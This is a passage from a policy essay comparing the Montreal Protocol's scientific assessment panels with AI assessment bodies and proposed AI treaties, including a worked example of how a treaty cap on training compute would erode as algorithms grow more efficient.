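The UN AI Panel took about two months to publish after the hack ended. In the CFC-11 case, TEAP's task force delivered its final report 16 months after scientists reported the rise in emissions. The AI panel's speed has a drawback: the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The Parties had requested the CFC-11 analysis, while the AI panel chose its own subject, and no government body has to respond to its work.

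### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older and covers only general-purpose AI and its risks. The UK government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Bengio, who has chaired it from the start, now helps lead both assessments. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in early 2025 and the second in February 2026.

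The UK gave the report's chair full editorial control. For the interim version, a panel of representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts but not block them. The report's procedures, summarized in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), require it to explain where experts disagree and allow it to record dissent. Ireland's representative recorded a dissent in 2024, saying the interim report was too negative. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that the interim report relied on published sources and had no way to use confidential company data.

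Two reports therefore exist, as the 2024 paper recommended, but scientists control both, whereas the paper proposed that governments negotiate the UN report. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led UN process might dilute the treatment of AI's risks while losing the political support that negotiation brings. The September brief deals directly with loss of control, which is some evidence against the first worry. The American objection suggests that the second was reasonable, although it isn't clear that negotiating the text would have won the United States over.

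### Where the reports go

| | Ozone panels | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | The Parties | The General Assembly set the broad subject; the panel chooses its briefs | The UK and supporting countries set the original scope |
| Who controls the text | The panels | The panel | The chair |
| Who receives it | Meeting of the Parties | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments at AI summits |
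| Binding decisions it formally feeds | Adjustments, amendments, exemptions | None | None |

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual UN meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups, lasting up to two days. The UN AI Panel presented its preliminary report at the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue cannot make or enforce rules. Its co-chairs write a summary, and in 2027 they will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance.

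Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that first called for the panel. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. The panel's next annual report is due before then, in time for the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The formal process therefore leads to a shared list of priorities and possibly a decision about the panel's future, but no new obligations.

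Even less procedure governs how governments use the International AI Safety Report. It informs summits, but no treaty or resolution requires governments to consider its findings before making a decision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) observes that many AI initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. A government could still use either report when drafting national law, which may be the reports' main practical effect.

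### Should assessment stay separate from rule-making?

Velasco and colleagues think the UN was right to give its AI panel no regulatory role. Their main example is UNSCEAR, which has assessed the effects of radiation since 1955 while leaving safety standards to bodies such as the IAEA. They argue that this separation protects scientists from political pressure and makes governments more willing to trust the results. They contrast UNSCEAR with an international assessment of agriculture in the 2000s, which involved more than 400 experts, criticized industrial farming and was rejected by the United States, Canada and Australia.

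The brief offers limited evidence for its conclusion. UNSCEAR's long survival is consistent with the argument, but the brief does not test that argument against panels that feed directly into a treaty. It also acknowledges that UNSCEAR depends on other bodies to act on its findings. The agricultural assessment had no power to regulate either, so its failure is better evidence against taking sides in a policy dispute than against links to rule-making. Velasco heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the panel's secretariat, so she has an interest in defending the panel's design.

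The ozone panels also leave the decisions to governments, as the HCFC and methyl bromide cases show. The case for separation is strong against letting experts make the rules, but the ozone panels have never made them. It is much weaker against a treaty that requires governments to base their decisions on an assessment but lets them reach their own conclusions.

But a formal link attracts pressure. Velasco and colleagues could fairly cite the methyl bromide dispute, in which governments changed the committee's procedures to favor applicants.

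But keeping a panel away from binding decisions does not guarantee its independence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants liked the idea of an IPCC for AI. But the paper warns that the IPCC's consensus procedure has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and that an AI equivalent would face similar pressure because developers have commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. The UN AI Panel has avoided the IPCC's problem by giving governments no say over its text, but it has not yet faced the pressure that the methyl bromide committee faced, because no country's obligations depend on its findings.

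## Could panels of this kind work under an AI treaty?

Several proposed AI treaties would make countries' obligations depend partly on what experts find. They differ on who would make the final decision, and none of them copies the Montreal arrangement, in which separate panels report to a meeting of all the Parties.

### Four proposals

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes the structure closest to that of the ozone treaties. Governments would first sign a framework convention with broad aims, as they did at Vienna in 1985, and then negotiate protocols with specific duties. An early protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by their risk of causing a global catastrophe. Systems with negligible risk would face no common rules, and those with manageable risk would need a license. Only a joint international laboratory could build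 systems with tolerable risk, and nobody could build systems with higher risk until better safeguards existed.

A scientific Commission would estimate the risk of each type of system and keep the estimates up to date. A political Council would decide how much risk each tier allows. The paper does not explain whether a system would change tier as soon as the Commission revised its estimate. If so, the Commission would be more powerful than any ozone panel, because its finding alone could ban a licensed product. Where scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to use the most cautious reasonable estimate. The Parties to the Montreal Protocol did roughly the opposite with methyl bromide, when they resolved doubts in the applicant's favor.

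Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, also favor a framework convention, but worry that conventions that start out vague often stay that way. They propose a hybrid that sets firm obligations from the start where states already agree and lists further protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. Countries that complied could get easier access to markets or to the benefits of AI. They list building scientific consensus among the convention's functions, but don't design a body to do it.

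Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt progress toward AI far more capable than humans. Their draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), requires approval for runs above 10^22, and restricts research into better algorithms. A Coalition Technical Body would run these controls and propose changes to them. An Executive Council would sit above it, with the United States and China as the only initial members. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change the cap immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's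 approval.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when a limit like this should be loosened. One option is to wait until a council of experts approves. Finke thinks this could be difficult because governments may weigh the risks differently, for example by caring more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or may be more or less cautious than the council overall. In either case, they would feel they had given up some sovereignty and might refuse to join. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether a model resists a specified set of attempts to misuse it.

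Finke's final recommendation gives experts less power. A new organization would spend up to five years working out the conditions for relaxing the limits, and the member states would then have to agree to them. If they failed to, they could either extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke took the idea from the Vienna Convention, but would apply the limits during the research because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

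| | Who assesses | Who changes the limits | Can one state block a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Three ozone panels | All the Parties | Not once it goes to a vote |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Commission | Council | Voting rule not specified |
| Villalobos and Maas | No body designed | Member states, mainly through protocols | Voting rule not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | Coalition Technical Body | Technical body, subject to the Executive Council | Yes, the United States or China |
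| Finke | New organization | Member states by agreement | Yes, in the main version |

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains the closest equivalent to a Montreal Protocol adjustment, since a new cap would bind every member without fresh ratification. But countries outside the Executive Council would have no vote on it. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that fewer decision-makers can act faster and that no agreement would work without both powers. However, this arrangement would also let either power keep a dangerously high cap in place.

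The draft would also have the Coalition Technical Body both approve training runs and advise on whether the rules were strict enough. The Protocol keeps these jobs separate, so TEAP assesses technology but does not license factories. Combining them would give the body some incentive to conclude that the runs it had approved were safe.

The agreement in Finke's plan expires after five years unless governments agree to extend it, so a government that wanted to resume unrestricted training could let the limits lapse by refusing. The Montreal Protocol's controls, by contrast, stay in force until the Parties change them.

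### An illustration: a cap on training compute

The following example is hypothetical and does not come from any of the four proposals. Suppose a treaty caps training compute at 10^24 FLOP, the figure in the draft by Scher and colleagues. One panel tests models trained under the cap and reports what they can do. A second panel reports the drawbacks of a lower cap, including which products developers would have to give up, and whether smaller models could do the same work. The Parties then vote on a new cap.

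A fixed compute cap gets looser every year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a published 2024 estimate, from a team led by Anson Ho, that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it falls 81-fold in four years, so a capability that needed 10^24 FLOP when the treaty began would then need about 1.2 × 10^22.

Training a model with 10^24 operations would take around two years on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Four years later, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days. That run would be only just large enough to need approval under the draft.

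Developers could match some models within the cap much sooner. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the cap. If the compute needed to match it fell threefold each year, a developer could legally train an equally capable model after about 15 months. A panel on a four-year cycle might not report this until nearly three years later.

The Protocol's two six-month notice periods would add about a year to the delay, even if everyone agreed. The table shows how far the compute needed for a given capability would fall between an assessment and when a new cap took effect. The rate of decline is uncertain, so the table also includes a slower and a faster rate.

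| Type of review | Time elapsed | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every four years, immediate effect | 4 years | 16 | 81 | 625 |
| Every four years, Montreal notice periods | 5 years | 32 | 243 | 3,125 |
| Yearly, immediate effect | 1 year | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Yearly, Montreal notice periods | 2 years | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| Triggered, in effect within 30 days | 1 month | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

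Moving to a yearly review makes the biggest difference, but shortening the notice periods matters too. Even a yearly review could miss a sudden advance. According to the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which equals roughly two years of ordinary progress at once.

A triggered review could catch such a jump. The treaty might require one whenever efficiency had doubled since the last review, which would take seven or eight months at the threefold rate, or whenever a model trained under the cap passed a specified test of dangerous capability. This would work only if the first panel tested models continuously. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the panel would have the material to do so, because inspectors would already be monitoring runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

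The second panel's job would also differ from TEAP's. When the Parties to the Protocol cut HCFCs, users had to replace chemicals they were already using. If the Parties to an AI treaty cut the compute cap to a third each year while algorithms became three times as efficient, the best developers could still build models as capable as before and would lose only the improvements they might otherwise have made. Developers with less efficient methods would fall behind, though, and some of them would probably be in poorer countries. The panel would need to estimate the effect on them separately, and the Parties might allow a grace period like the one the Protocol gave developing countries.

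Lowering the cap cannot solve the problem indefinitely. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires countries to place any cluster larger than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. If that limit also had to shrink threefold a year, it would fall below a single chip within three years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore restricts research on algorithms, to slow the algorithmic progress that makes lower limits necessary. A panel could tell the Parties how quickly the cap was losing its effect, but only the research restrictions would address the cause.

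The effects of a late decision would also be harder to reverse than in the ozone case. Chlorine in the atmosphere declines slowly once emissions stop, but a published model can stay in use as long as anyone keeps a copy. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models that already exceeded their proposed cap in mid-2025. They did not think it was feasible to stop people from using the openly released ones, so their draft limits further training of such models instead.

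### Does the analogy hold?

Villalobos and Maas warn that proposals for AI institutions often rely on superficial analogies and risk copying bodies that do not suit the problem. The ozone comparison is open to at least five objections.

**No AI treaty is yet in force for a panel to serve.** The Council of Europe (2026) describes its convention on AI, human rights and democracy as the first binding international treaty of its kind, and by June it had 21 signatories, including the United States but not China. It needs five ratifications to take effect, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, and by late October 2026 only the European Union had ratified it. Villalobos and Maas add that the convention makes exceptions for national security and for work done before a system is deployed, which would leave out much of what a compute cap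 is meant to control.

The ozone panels also came after their treaty, so the lack of an AI treaty is no reason to put off designing a panel. For the same reason, the ozone record offers little guidance on how to get a treaty. Governments went from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol in under three years, but Villalobos and Maas point out that the first protocol to the climate convention took effect eleven years after the convention. A framework convention on AI could lead to a protocol quickly or slowly.

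**AI risk has no agreed measure.** SAP can give each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage done by a kilogram of it with that done by a kilogram of CFC-11. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that methods for measuring AI risk are at an early stage. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, so they would limit compute, which inspectors can count.

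The best reply is that a treaty can work with an imperfect measure if a panel keeps correcting it. An AI panel could revise the relationship between compute and capability, much as the Parties can adjust the ozone-depleting potentials. But two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly, whereas a kilogram of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever makes it. Developers could also improve a model in ways that would not count toward the cap, such as letting it use more computation on each answer. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition a treaty sets, regardless of its purpose. An AI panel would therefore have to revise its measure much more often, while people were trying to get around it.

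**It is unclear what would count as a substitute in AI.** Refrigerator makers wanted a gas that cooled, and the damage to ozone was a side effect that another gas could avoid. In AI, the useful ability and the dangerous one are often the same. A model that can design a new medicine may also be able to help design a toxin.

Most users of ozone-depleting chemicals changed their process, contained the gas better or did without, and AI has rough counterparts to these options. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets people keep running existing models and allows exceptions, some of them above the cap, for self-driving cars and medical technology. The joint laboratory proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues resembles containment, since it would allow a risky system to exist under tighter control. A second panel could therefore ask, for each use, whether an older or narrower model would be good enough.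 This would work well for reading X-rays but badly for a general assistant, which appeals to people because it can do almost anything. Developers would also have a strong incentive to describe a general model as a medical one, and the panel would face the kind of pressure that the methyl bromide committee did.

**The evidence and the experts are inside a few companies.** Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. They quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. TEAP has shown that a panel can use company engineers if it has rules on conflicts of interest. But TEAP could draw on many industries, including customers who were happy to stop using the chemicals. An AI panel would have to recruit heavily from the companies whose main product it was assessing.

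A treaty could help a panel more with evidence than with experts. Under the draft, anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Staff of the technical body could examine the data under supervision and request copies of the model, though inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. TEAP, the UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report have no comparable powers. However, the technical body would pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments, which companies and their governments might see as handing trade secrets to a rival.

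**Governments see AI as a strategic asset.** Few governments thought their security depended on CFCs. Scher and colleagues reply with examples from arms control, where rivals have accepted numerical limits on things they valued highly. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

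These examples show that rivals can agree to a cap, but they give little support for changing one by vote, as the Montreal Protocol does. Under the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side verified the other's compliance, and neither could be outvoted. Finke's survey of past treaties also shows that major powers sometimes withdraw. Japan ended the naval treaty, and the United States left a treaty on missile defense in 2002. No country has withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol, but a government outvoted on a compute cap would have far more reason to leave than one outvoted on a refrigerant. An AI treaty might therefore need to give the leading powers a veto at first, despite the risk of deadlock.

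### The United States and China in late 2026

The two governments have begun to talk, but about narrower matters. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they held a dialogue on AI in September while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. On 26 September, after a summit in Washington, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

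After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

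None of these reported steps limits training or gives an expert body a role. They resemble the first stage of the approach that Scher and colleagues suggest, which starts with transparency and confidence-building because they see no political will yet for the full agreement. Their draft of that agreement goes much further. American and Chinese inspectors would be stationed in each other's data centers, and either side could stop a training run from starting.
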